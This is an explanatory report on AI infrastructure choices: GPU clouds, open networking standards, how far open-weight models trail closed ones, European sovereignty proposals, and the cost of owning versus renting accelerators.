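The agency's engineer could do all this on bare machines, but it is much harder with hundreds of servers. GPUs and cables fail often enough in a large cluster that somebody has to find the faulty machine, remove it and restart the job. CoreWeave tests its machines before it hands them over, monitors them and replaces those that fail. It also runs Slurm on top of Kubernetes, so that training jobs and finished services can share a cluster. In 2025 it bought Weights & Biases, whose software researchers use to record and compare training runs. Bajarin rates CoreWeave's orchestration software, which places jobs on machines and keeps them running, as the best among the independent clouds.

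Nebius has gone further towards finished services. It runs open-weight models for customers through Token Factory, and it owns Tavily, a search service for AI agents. Token Factory charges by the amount of text a model processes and generates, much as Amazon Bedrock does, but Bedrock also offers closed models such as Anthropic's Claude.

The larger difference is in the services around the model. When an employee leaves a company that keeps everything on AWS, an administrator can end that person's access to the model, the documents it reads and the logs by closing one account. A company that rents GPUs elsewhere has to connect these systems itself. STL Partners finds that most independent clouds lack managed databases, monitoring tools and integrated identity management, and have fewer locations, which makes it harder to keep a backup running in another region. For these reasons, Bajarin expects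 training to go wherever chips are available at a good price, and everyday inference in large companies to stay close to the platforms that already hold their data.

STL Partners advises companies to run AI work on a GPU cloud and general computing on a hyperscaler. The translation agency could easily do this, since contracts are small files. This split would be less attractive for a hospital with years of scans in one cloud and its GPUs in another.

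The extra services also make a stack a little less modular. Slurm jobs and Kubernetes services can move from CoreWeave to another provider, but CoreWeave's tools for finding and replacing broken machines cannot. Customers without their own specialists benefit most from these tools, so they would lose the most by switching.

### Open networks and chip links

Supporters of modular stacks want the same freedom in hardware, where Nvidia has the strongest position. Their best-known efforts are Ultra Ethernet, for traffic between racks, and UALink, for the much faster links between GPUs inside a rack.

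In early 2022, AMD, Broadcom, HPE, Intel and Microsoft began the work that became Ultra Ethernet, according to *Ultra Ethernet’s Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025). Ordinary Ethernet usually sends all of one transfer along a single route, so thousands of GPUs can be left waiting for data on a congested route while other routes are free. Ultra Ethernet network cards spread the data over many routes. They put each piece in its place in memory even if it arrives out of order, and resend only the pieces that go missing. The cards do most of this work, so operators can keep their existing switches.

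The consortium published its first full specification in June 2025. By July 2026 it had reached version 1.0.3, at 573 pages, and IP Infusion, a network software company, says that version 1.1 followed in October. AMD already sells compatible network cards. StorageReview's *Broadcom Thor Ultra* covers an 800-gigabit card that Broadcom has introduced and presents as fully compliant and able to work with any compliant switch.

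It is harder to tell how well equipment from different companies works together. The trade outlet BTW Media found that manufacturers mostly certify their own compliance, and that nobody has published a full register of independent tests or a count of large deployments. Many features are also optional, so two networks with the same label can behave quite differently. Performance claims also need care. AMD says its newest card shortens the training of a language model by 13%, but that figure comes from a simulation of 8,000 GPUs that assumes ideal behaviour, according to Fierce Network's *AMD's Helios bets AI networking on open Ethernet* (2026).

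InfiniBand had about 80% of the market for AI cluster networks in 2023, but Ethernet accounted for about two-thirds of switch sales in AI clusters in the first quarter of 2026, according to Dell'Oro figures reported by Fierce Network. Most of those Ethernet sales were probably not Ultra Ethernet, whose products had only begun to reach customers. Some were from Nvidia's Spectrum-X line. Nvidia's InfiniBand sales also more than tripled in the same quarter.

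UALink has had a more difficult year. AMD, Cisco, HPE, Intel and others founded the group in May 2024 to create a public alternative to NVLink, and ABI Research expected the first commercial products at the end of 2026. AMD's Helios, a rack of 72 MI455X GPUs launched in July, sends UALink messages inside Ethernet traffic so that Ethernet switches can carry them. Tom's Hardware's *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects* (2026) said that this could slow some workloads and that Helios racks with native UALink would also become available.

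In December, however, the chip company Marvell cancelled its native UALink switches and turned to Ethernet-based links (Shilov, 2026, *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches*). So the open rivals to NVLink that customers can use in late 2026 run over Ethernet. A slide from Broadcom (2026) lists four ways of carrying chip-to-chip traffic over Ethernet, including its own, AMD's and Meta's. These methods may be able to share switches, but accelerators that use different methods probably cannot work together in one rack. Nvidia, meanwhile, has begun to let other companies connect their chips to NVLink, on its own terms.

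According to Lockwood's *AMD Helios*, the Helios rack follows the Open Compute Project's Open Rack Wide design, which Meta introduced. HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro were all due to begin shipping Helios systems in the last quarter of 2026, so a buyer can choose who builds the rack. But the GPUs, CPUs and network cards all come from AMD, and the switch that links the GPUs comes from HPE and Broadcom. AMD (2026) told customers in July that frontier AI "requires integrated rack architectures", and Nvidia makes the same argument for its own racks. Open standards give customers more choice of rack maker and network supplier, but at the largest scale customers no longer buy the parts separately.

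### How close open-weight models are to the best closed ones

The case for a modular stack depends on having a good model to run on it. Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by four months between January and May 2026, about a month more than it estimated in October 2025. The best closed models led by an average of 8 points on its index, which combines many benchmarks. That lead is similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

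Kimi K3, released after that measurement, did better than its predecessors. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that it ranked fourth in the world on a broad index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and was the first open model to lead WebDev Arena, where people compare web pages that models have built. In its own report, Moonshot rated it slightly behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

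For SemiAnalysis's *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) tested open and closed models on a set of coding, research and office tasks. They accept that Kimi K3 may score higher than Fable 5 on this set, but they still use Fable for daily work. They think Anthropic has built better products around its model, and that developers can train a model to do well on public benchmarks without making it equally good at real work.

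They also found that open models are catching up faster. DeepSeek took eight and a half months to match o1-preview, the model with which OpenAI popularized step-by-step reasoning in September 2024. Moonshot took less than five months to pass Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which they treat as the first reliable agent. But these figures measure only the time needed to reach the model that opened each period. OpenAI and Anthropic have released a new model every 51 days on average in the latest period, so a company that has caught up with last winter's best model still trails the best models available this summer.

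Measurements of narrower skills mostly show a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two such measurements from the autumn of 2026, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports one from the UK's AI Security Institute.

| What the tests measured | Published | Lag of the best open-weight models | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, from many benchmarks | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
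| Cyber skills | August 2026 | 4–7 months | Semafor |
| Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber skills | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

The measured gap between open and closed models can depend as much on the choice of test as on the skill tested. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Models may have seen the public questions in training, or developers may have tuned them on similar ones, so a buyer should give more weight to private tests, including its own.

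A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in what a model can do. British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 a set of 41 recent security flaws in the engine that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 did not gain full control in any of them, while the best closed models did so in about 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, against six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance from them.

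The translation agency would probably not notice a gap of several months, and it can test the model on old contracts before it commits. A security company that needs to find flaws before attackers do has a much better reason to pay for a closed model. Many customers are evidently satisfied with open ones. According to Cloutier and colleagues, Fireworks, which runs open models for others, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day by August 2026, twice the volume OpenAI's developer service handled at the end of March.

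### Most modular stacks still rest on Nvidia

The obvious objection is that most of these stacks run on Nvidia chips. CoreWeave, Nebius and most of their competitors rent out mainly Nvidia GPUs, and Nvidia has invested in several of them. ABI Research attributes part of CoreWeave's success to its specially built InfiniBand network, which is also Nvidia technology. Companies that promise to open up the network can depend on Nvidia too. Upscale, a start-up that Nvidia backs, launched a product in October 2026 that joins clusters with Nvidia's Spectrum-X Ethernet chips, according to *Nvidia-backed Upscale takes on AI networking silos with Token Fabric* (Kerner, 2026).

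Most GPU clouds rent out the same Nvidia chips, but customers still benefit from having a choice of provider. If one cloud raises its prices, goes bankrupt or has to follow the orders of an unwelcome government, the customer can move the same software to another cloud with the same GPUs. This doesn't protect the customer if Nvidia raises its prices or the American government restricts the chips, because all of those clouds would be affected.

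AMD is now a serious alternative to Nvidia, and the main one. OpenAI and Meta have each agreed to take 6 gigawatts of its GPUs over several years, and Anthropic up to 2 gigawatts. Fierce Network notes that such totals depend on milestones and that AMD has promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic as part of their deal, so the totals are not simply evidence that customers prefer its chips. For ordinary buyers, better evidence comes from Signal65, an independent testing firm, which found AMD's previous generation competitive with Nvidia's B200 on several open models. Andrew Dieckmann, who runs AMD's data-centre GPU business and so has an interest in the claim, says customers hardly ever raise CUDA with him any more.

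The companies with the largest AMD orders have engineers who work directly with AMD to adapt their software. The translation agency has no such engineers, and fewer clouds would offer it AMD machines than Nvidia ones. It could still avoid custom CUDA code and test its translation service on a rented AMD server for a week before renewing its contract. If the service works, the agency can mention AMD as an alternative in the negotiations, even if it stays with Nvidia.

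## The cases for full and for partial national control

Most countries, like the customers of GPU clouds, depend on American chips. By CSET's count, the United States controls 75% of the world's AI computing power and China 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries.

Some politicians and companies in those countries want to own as much of the stack as possible, while others want to control only the layers that matter most.

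### Buying European first

President Emmanuel Macron argued for European ownership at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025. He said Europe did not want to be a customer of big American and Chinese suppliers, and he called this "a refusal of being a vassal" (Daily Sabah, 2025). He also argued that without large technology companies of its own, Europe could have the best regulations in the world and still not "be regulating anything" (TRT World, 2025). A regulator can fine a foreign company, but it has little to bargain with if hospitals and tax offices cannot work without that company.

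At another conference in Paris that month, Macron complained that the EU had a "non-European preference de facto". In contrast, he said, only Chinese suppliers have a chance in China, and the United States favours American ones, according to CSET, which quotes the speech. He wanted a European preference in public procurement and sovereignty criteria in the selection of AI gigafactories, the very large data centres that the EU plans to support.

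Others at the Berlin summit made narrower promises. Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised the German federal administration "sovereign digital workplaces" within three years but left open whether it would give up Microsoft Office, according to heise's *Sovereignty Summit*. In its account of the summit, Numeum, a French trade body for digital companies, supports a European preference in public and private purchasing, but only "where quality solutions exist". That condition would let buyers choose an American service whenever the European one is worse.

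EuroStack, a campaign group for European technology, proposes a stricter plan in *A Proposed Framework for a “Buy European” Regulation of Strategic Digital Procurement* (2025). It warns that American hyperscalers must obey American orders to disclose data, whatever their European subsidiaries have promised. Data stored in Europe can also depend entirely on closed foreign software, in what EuroStack calls "sovereign prisons". EuroStack also argues that public contracts with American hyperscalers help pay for the research of Europe's competitors.

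EuroStack estimates that Europe's digital dependence costs it €360 billion a year in lost economic value. This is a poor measure of the harm, because European buyers get services for their money and might pay more for a substitute. The argument about research does not depend on this figure. Even if Amazon charges a fair price, it can spend some of its European revenue on improving its product, and a European rival does not have that money to spend.

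Under EuroStack's proposed regulation, a bidder would first have to show that its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the EU or a closely associated country such as Norway, and that nobody outside those countries controls it. Buyers would reject bidders that failed this test and score the rest on their use of open standards and open-source software, whether they run the service entirely from Europe, how well they protect data, and how much of their research they do in Europe. Buyers could also make some of these criteria compulsory.

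EuroStack's criteria would produce some odd results. The AWS European Sovereign Cloud would fail immediately because Amazon owns it. Bleu, which runs Microsoft's software, would probably pass the ownership test because Orange and Capgemini own it, and it would lose marks for closed software only at the scoring stage. A French cloud with Nvidia GPUs in every rack could score well because the criteria do not mention chips.

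The World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement normally forbids this kind of discrimination, so EuroStack relies on an exception for essential security interests. Using it seems reasonable for defence systems or health records, but less so for a town's library catalogue.

Public buyers are only part of the market, and EuroStack's *Organizing “Demand Pull”, Not Just “Supply Push”* (2026) deals with private ones. The first bank to move to a European cloud pays for the migration and finds the faults, while its competitors can wait until the service is better and the move is cheaper. Since every bank can reason this way, few move, and European suppliers do not get the orders they need to improve. EuroStack wants companies in the same sector to form buyers' alliances that pool part of their purchasing and share the risks of moving. An alliance could start with an emergency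 package of European services that members test in calm times and switch on if a hyperscaler cuts them off.

EuroStack offers to organise these alliances as a neutral party with no commercial interest, although one of the proposal's four drafters works at Upsun, a cloud company. Large data-centre owners weakened established hardware suppliers in much the same way through the Open Compute Project. But those buyers were a few giant companies that already employed engineers to design their own servers, while a group of pension funds would have to hire such engineers.

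Telecoms companies also want a share of public money. Connect Europe (2026), their trade body, welcomes the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act and asks for more public demand and investment support for European providers. It wants sovereignty requirements to be ambitious but "proportionate", and it worries that special zones for fast data-centre permits would mostly help large incumbents. It prefers EU support for small sites near users, many of which its members could build in their old telephone exchanges.

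Jordan Heiber of the US Chamber of Commerce, whose members would lose sales, objects that the EU bill confuses whether a supplier can give the customer control over a system with where the supplier has its headquarters. Heiber argues that this turns a legitimate security aim into industrial policy for national champions. ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours open trade, points out that American companies responded to European data rules by creating sovereign versions of their clouds, so strict requirements can improve what Europeans buy without excluding anyone.

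Both objections are stronger for some risks than for others. If a customer holds the only encryption keys, a foreign parent may have no readable data to hand over. But encryption cannot keep a service running after its owner has to stop supplying it, so EuroStack is right that ownership matters for that risk.

The EU has already tried a small version of the preference. In April 2026 it awarded a tender for sovereign cloud services worth up to €180 million over six years, according to the European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026). That averages at most €30 million a year for the EU's own institutions, in a European cloud infrastructure market of about €73 billion a year. The contract may teach the Commission how to buy such services, but it is too small to change what European companies can offer.

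### Public and open-source infrastructure instead of champions

Open Future, a European think tank, shares the worry about American hyperscalers but doubts that relying on European companies would solve the problem. Its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystems Strategy* (2026) says that European technology firms can accept a foreign takeover, and that a closed European product locks customers in as firmly as an American one. Its *Beyond Open Source* (2026) warns that public bodies that simply move to European providers risk "replacing one set of corporate dependencies with another".

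Suppose a ministry moves its records to a European cloud and stores them in the provider's proprietary database. If an American firm then buys the provider, the ministry depends on an American company again, despite having paid for a migration. If it had used an open-source database, another provider could take over the same software and data. Open Future calls this a credible exit. EuroStack also wants open-source software, but it puts ownership first and scores openness afterwards. Open Future would make openness the general rule and allow a preference for European owners where a particular dependence is dangerous.

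In *Cloud infrastructure as a foundation for digital sovereignty*, written for Open Future, Warso and Singh (2026) explain why an ownership rule would leave much of the problem unsolved. Hyperscalers make most of their cloud profit on computing, storage and networking, and can offer databases and developer tools at little or no profit to attract customers. A smaller company that sells only a database has to make money on it. European providers can therefore charge less for machines and still lose the customer. Warso and Singh would require every provider to sell and price infrastructure, platform and software separately, so that a specialist could compete on one layer.

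Warso and Singh also blame the consultancies that help many public bodies choose a cloud, because these firms have trained their staff on hyperscalers' platforms and share revenue with the hyperscalers. Warso and Singh want the firms to disclose such payments, and want bidders to prove during the tender that they can move a typical workload to a competitor's platform.

Warso and Singh's earlier brief, *From Public Investment to Public Value* (2025), proposed that EU-based sovereign providers should get half of public-sector cloud spending by 2034. They deliberately did not treat AI as a main route to sovereignty, because they thought its promise was still largely speculative. That position was already weak for a government that has to buy AI systems, and it is weaker now that more than a billion people use AI.

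Tarkowski and Sieker (2026) argue in *European Public AI* that the EU should support a family of open-source models as public infrastructure, together with public computing, shared training data and open software. They think anyone should be able to use these on equal terms. In their view, what gets built should depend on public needs, and public bodies should fund, run or at least supervise it. They warn that the EU cannot become sovereign through computing power alone, because public money for machines may subsidise closed models that run on them.

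The plan's weakness is that a licence does not provide anyone to run the servers, fix security holes and answer support calls at night. Open Future cites a 2024 survey in which 60% of European open-source maintainers worked unpaid, and it wants long-term public funding for this work. A public model would need the same support, plus a great deal of computing each time its developers replaced it.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, calls it a global commons and criticises demands for "open source controlled by Europe". Much of open source's value to Europe, which has few large technology companies, is that Europeans can build on code from anywhere instead of starting from scratch. Before the EU's budget talks, Krewer (2025), in *Looking for an Exit*, described Europe as torn between widening its support for open research and reserving the money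 for European participants.

### Choosing which layers to control

CSET rejects the choice between full control and full openness and wants policymakers to discuss "partial sovereignty" openly. For example, a country can train its own language model on American chips, or store its data at home and use a foreign model. Countries behind the frontier may reasonably care more about adopting AI quickly than about owning it.

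CSET names three motives for wanting control. The first is national interest, which covers security, jobs and domestic industry. The second is technological sovereignty, the wish to control sensitive data and critical infrastructure and to avoid relying on foreign technology. The third is soft power, or influence through values, standards and culture. Such influence from the US and China may lead smaller countries to seek control. CSET assigns all three motives to India, but only one main motive to each of the other four countries it studies.

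| Country | Main motives, according to CSET | What it develops at home | What it gets from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Technological sovereignty | Models from Mistral and others, data centres, early chip designs | Chips from Nvidia and AMD |
| India | All three | Models for Indian languages, public computing, datasets | American GPUs and much of its cloud |
| Singapore | Soft power | Open models for Southeast Asian languages, rules for data and AI | Advanced chips, and American and Chinese clouds |

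The other two cases, the United States and China, are the only countries with anything close to a full stack.

Which layer of the stack a government controls should depend on its motive, although CSET does not say this explicitly. A government that fears foreign access to medical records needs to control where its models run and who runs them, but it can use a foreign model. One that wants good answers in Tamil needs data and money for fine-tuning. One that wants a domestic industry has to buy from domestic firms even when a foreign service is better.

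Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, divide the subject into four pillars: data, compute, models and norms. They work at the consultancy Accenture but write in a personal capacity. Norms, the least familiar pillar, matter because a country can own a data centre and a model and still get advice that reflects another society's values if most of the training text came from there. Control can also weaken after launch, as updates and connections to foreign services change how the model behaves. Singh and Sengupta therefore treat sovereignty as a matter of degree that needs continuous work, and call the aim "managed interdependence".

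In one simple mathematical model of the choice, a government divides a fixed budget among the pillars, and each pillar gets a score between 0 and 1. Spending *x* on data, for example, gives data a score of 1 − e^(−*ax*), where *a* measures how well the country turns money into capacity. If *a* is 1 per billion dollars, the first billion raises the score from 0 to 0.63 and the second adds only 0.23.

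The models pillar gets a bonus of *θ* × *D* × *C*, where *D* and *C* are the scores for data and compute and *θ* is the strength of the link between them. If *θ* is 0.5, a country that scores 0.5 on both data and compute gains 0.125 on models, while one that scores 0.8 on compute and 0.2 on data gains only 0.08. A government that buys a supercomputer before it has useful data gets less control over models than it might expect from its spending.

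The overall sovereignty score, *S*, is a weighted average of the four pillars, with weights that reflect the government's priorities. The government also chooses a level of openness, *O*, from 0 for isolation to 1 for full participation in international networks. It tries to make this total as large as possible:

*αS* + (1 − *α*) × *g* ln(1 + *kO*) − *λpO*

Here *α* is the importance of sovereignty compared with openness. The middle term is the benefit of openness, which grows more slowly as openness increases (*g* and *k* set its size and shape). The last term is the risk, where *p* is the exposure that each step of openness adds and *λ* is the weight the government gives that exposure. It follows that the government should divide its spending so that the last dollar in each pillar adds the same amount to *S*, and should open up until the benefit of a little more openness equals the added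 risk.

Solving for the second rule gives *O* = (1 − *α*)*g*/(*λp*) − 1/*k*, as long as the answer lies between 0 and 1. A government that fears exposure more has a higher *λ* and chooses less openness. But the formula leaves out what the country has built, so it gives the same level of openness for a country with ample computing of its own as for a country with none, although the first would lose far less if a foreign supplier left. Nobody can measure *α* or *λ* either. The model helps show why spending should be balanced, but it is much less useful for deciding how far to trust foreign suppliers.

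Singh and Sengupta apply the model to India, which they find stronger in data, compute and norms than in AI models. They advise India to invest in data and compute together and to set rules for managing AI models after launch. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have more money and put more weight on control, but under the model they should still stay partly open.

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and the cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. They conclude that countries with little existing capability cannot keep up with frontier training and should not try. Older model capabilities quickly become cheap to reproduce, so a determined country can build something like last year's best model, but it will always be behind the frontier.

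They recommend controlling inference instead. A government would run open-weight or licensed models on domestic machines for its own sensitive work and for critical infrastructure, at a cost of tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning an open-weight model for a national language costs less than $10 million. Independent testing and a supply of trained staff would cost tens of millions a year, and laws that let the state inspect AI systems would cost little.

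Open-weight models are a hedge against losing access to closed ones, which the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed can happen. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves, because a foreign government can also shut down the website that distributes them. Stored weights are useless without machines to run them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 connected accelerators for Kimi K3, which would cost roughly $2 million to $3 million at the cost per GPU implied by Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for large clusters, excluding electricity and staff. A budget of $100 million could buy 30 to 50 such groups, enough for a good deal of government work.

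Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations that use closed models to have at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and an open-weight model as a fallback. In practice, the countries that produce these models are the United States and China, so an American ally may find this advice hard to follow. Woodward and Rogoyski also want governments to negotiate guarantees of access, with published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation and remedies.

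India has a supercomputer with American chips and Emirati funding. Small states could also pool their money, as EU countries do in the EuroHPC supercomputing programme. Shared machines are cheaper for each member, but the agreement has to specify who gets priority in a crisis, when every member will want to use them.

Physical limits narrow the choice further. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) separates legal sovereignty from the practical ability to run a system. A region without enough power, cooling or fibre might handle batch analysis, which can wait for spare electricity, but not large training runs, even if the data centre changed owners.

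### How the two cases answer each other

Hardly anyone in the European camp wants to build the whole AI stack. EuroStack calls "Where are Europe's hyperscalers?" the wrong question. Warso and Singh say Europe should not copy every part of the existing system, and Tarkowski and Sieker consider a fully sovereign AI stack neither achievable nor desirable. CSET's false choice describes political speeches better than it describes these proposals. Both camps would run sensitive work on domestic machines, use open-weight models and pool several countries' budgets.

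Woodward and Rogoyski differ from EuroStack on whether it matters who owns the supplier. They want domestic control of the machines that run critical services, so that hospitals and power grids keep working, but they don't set a nationality test for the companies that sell those machines. EuroStack also wants Europe to have its own industry, and buying only a secure reserve of computing does little for that. If every government buys a small reserve and uses American clouds for everything else, European suppliers may never get the orders that would make them competitive.

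Advocates of partial control also give less thought to who benefits from it. CSET tells American policymakers that the United States can stay closely tied to its allies through "critical chokepoints" such as advanced chips, cloud services and models, even as those allies seek more autonomy. That is sensible advice for Washington, but a French minister could cite the same chokepoints as a reason to buy European.

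The history of satellite navigation provides another argument for ownership. The United States could deny others its GPS service in a crisis, and Europe, though an ally, built Galileo because no assurance of access was fully credible. Woodward and Rogoyski offer this as a warning to producer countries, but it also casts doubt on the guarantees they want dependent states to negotiate. The comparison is limited because a navigation system provides much the same service for years, whereas a frontier model falls behind within months. A European equivalent for AI would therefore need huge new investment every year.

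Preferring European suppliers would do little to protect against a cut in chip supplies, which would hit European-owned clouds as hard as American ones. The case for it also assumes that European companies will use guaranteed orders to improve, which Warso and Singh doubt. European providers' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to about 15% in 2022 and has been steady since. Because the market is growing by 24% a year, they can keep that share and remain profitable without the risk of competing with hyperscalers. Reserved contracts could make that position even more comfortable.

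Better evidence on this could come from public buyers that have begun to switch, such as the German state of Schleswig-Holstein. If their suppliers add services and win private customers, EuroStack's argument that demand is the bottleneck becomes much stronger. If the suppliers keep selling the same few services at higher prices, governments should limit the preference to critical systems.

The case for partial control depends heavily on open-weight models. It holds up well while companies such as Moonshot keep publishing models a few months behind the best closed ones. If they stopped, or if Washington pressed its allies not to use Chinese models, a stored copy would still work but would fall further behind newer models. Woodward and Rogoyski think models that trail the best ones would be enough for much routine defensive security work, such as sorting security logs and deciding which flaws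 to fix first, but not for keeping up with an attacker who has a newer model.

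## Which stack costs less for the same work

A government that buys accelerators for its sensitive work pays for them whether or not its ministries use them. A company that rents them by the hour can stop paying when a job ends, but each hour costs more. A customer who calls a model through an integrated service pays only for input and output text. All three prices start from what an hour on an accelerator costs its owner.

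### What an accelerator-hour costs its owner

Suppose a company borrows *K* dollars at interest rate *r* to buy an accelerator, with its share of the server and network, and uses it for *n* years. It repays the loan in *n* equal yearly payments of *A* dollars. A payment due in *t* years is worth *A*/(1 + *r*)^*t* today, and all the payments together must be worth *K*. Adding them up gives *K* = *A* × (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*))/*r*, so each payment is

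*A* = *K* × *r*/(1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*))

The company also pays a yearly running cost, *O*, for electricity, repairs and staff. A year has 8,760 hours, and the accelerator does useful work for a share *u* of them, its utilisation. One useful hour therefore costs

(*K* × *r*/(1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*)) + *O*)/(8,760 × *u*)

An accelerator bought for $50,000 at 10% interest and used for five years would require yearly payments of $13,190. Running costs of $3,000 a year bring the total to $16,190. At 80% utilisation, or 7,008 hours a year, each hour of work costs $2.31. At 40% it costs $4.62, because the owner pays nearly the same bills for half the work. If the chip earns money for only three years, an hour at 80% utilisation costs $3.30.

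Buyers rarely publish what they pay, but the data-centre company IREN has disclosed enough about one large deal to replace these round numbers. In November 2025 it agreed to supply Microsoft with 200 megawatts of Nvidia GB300 GPUs for five years for about $9.7 billion, and to buy the GPUs and related equipment from Dell for $5.8 billion, TechInformed reports. If the sites hold about 76,000 GPUs, or one per 2.6 kilowatts, including each GPU's share of the other equipment, *K* is about $76,000. IREN expects to keep about 85% of the revenue after running costs, according to MarketBeat's *IREN Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), which puts those costs at about $3,800 per GPU a year. IREN borrowed $3.6 billion for the GPUs at 6.0%, according to The Energy Mag, and the rate is probably that low because Microsoft is the customer.

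A smaller buyer would do worse on every input. It would pay more interest, lease space and spread its engineers over fewer machines. It may also pay more for hardware, since Nvidia has reportedly told some of its biggest customers that whole systems will cost over 15% more from early 2027 (Novaknown's *Nvidia Told Major Customers AI Systems Will Cost 15% More* (2026)). The last row of the table adds 15% to the hardware price and assumes running costs of $10,000 a year, which is a guess.

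| Owner's assumptions | Cost per useful hour at 80% utilisation | At 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Round-number example: $50,000, 10%, five years | $2.31 | $4.62 |
| IREN's GB300s: $76,000, 6%, five years | $3.12 | $6.23 |
| The same GPUs at 10% interest | $3.40 | $6.81 |
| The same GPUs at 10%, useful for three years | $4.90 | $9.81 |
| Small buyer in 2027: $87,400, 10%, five years | $4.72 | $9.43 |

IREN has sold Microsoft every GPU-hour, so its utilisation is in effect 100% and its cost is about $2.49 per GPU-hour. Microsoft pays about $2.91 for each of those hours, whether or not it uses them. The 42-cent difference has to pay for the buildings, which the 85% margin leaves out, before IREN makes any profit. The $2.49 estimate looks reasonable next to SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar*, which puts the cost of owning a GB300 at $2.31 an hour for a large hyperscaler.

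### Rental prices fell in 2025 and rose in 2026

In June 2025 AWS cut its on-demand prices for H100 servers by up to 45%, according to *Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances* (2025). By October a one-year H100 contract cost about $1.70 an hour. Then demand for Anthropic's Claude and for open models such as GLM and Kimi rose sharply, and by March 2026 the same contract cost $2.35, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

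AWS raised the price of reserved GPU capacity by about 15% in January 2026. It has always said that these prices follow supply and demand, but cloud economist Corey Quinn called an identical rise in every region "a policy decision" (InfoQ, 2026). AWS raised prices by about another 20% in July (Converge Digest, *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations*, 2026). By October it was charging $5.97 an hour for a reserved H100 (IntuitionLabs, *H100 Rental Prices Compared*, 2025), up from $3.93 in March 2025.

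The independent clouds raised their prices too. CoreWeave used to charge $68.80 an hour for a server with eight B200s, according to CoreWeave's *Instance Pricing*, and now charges $115.04. Nebius raised its on-demand GPU prices by 17% to 21% on 1 October, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.

The table gives prices per GPU-hour from late 2026. The AWS prices for B200s and B300s come from *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* and took effect in July. The medians come from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which tracks posted prices at dozens of providers.

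| Supplier and terms | H100 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, reserved and prepaid | $5.97 | $12.36 | $14.04 |
| CoreWeave, on demand | $8.07 | $14.38 | $18.80 |
| CoreWeave, interruptible | $2.78 | $5.01 | $5.40 |
| Nebius, on demand | $4.50 | $8.50 | $9.50 |
| Median of providers, on demand | $3.92 | $7.99 | $9.32 |

Independent clouds often advertise themselves as the cheap option. Mike Dorosh of Gartner says many of them cost up to 60–70% less than hyperscalers' GPU machines, according to Computer Weekly. Nebius's H100 price is roughly that far below Google's, which was listed at about $11.06 an hour in July (IntuitionLabs, *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026*). But Nebius is only 25% cheaper than a reserved H100 at AWS, and CoreWeave's on-demand price is higher than AWS's reserved price. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0* had already found that CoreWeave could charge 10–15% more than rivals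 such as Nebius and Lambda because its clusters were better run. The choice of provider and contract can therefore affect cost more than whether the provider is a hyperscaler.

Posted prices also overstate what many customers pay. In mid-October an index of completed H100 rentals at independent clouds was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026)). The two measures cover different providers and days, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable, but buyers can expect to negotiate.

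Some buyers cannot get capacity at any listed price. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says AWS has largely sold out of big committed blocks through 2027, though it reserves some capacity for on-demand customers. In early November, Sarı could confirm that only 10% of B300 listings were available, compared with 30% of H100 listings.

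Long contracts have become more expensive as well. IREN's recent three-year deals bring in more than $20 million a year per megawatt, about twice the rate in the Microsoft contract, although some may be for newer chips. Customers also prepay 45% to 55% of the estimated cost of the GPUs, according to Pulse 2.0's *IREN*. This prepayment is effectively a loan to the provider, so the interest the customer gives up is part of the cost of renting.

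### How long an accelerator keeps its value

People disagree most about *n*, the number of years a chip stays useful. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against companies, argued in 2025 that big technology companies inflate their profits by spreading the cost of AI chips over too many years. A $76,000 GPU costs $12,667 a year in the accounts if its price is spread evenly over six years, and $25,333 a year if it is spread over three. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, describes the company's hardware as durable and easy to rent out. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports both views, along with a price that favours Huang's. On 7 September the four-year-old H100 rented for $3.28 an hour, 22% more than a month earlier.

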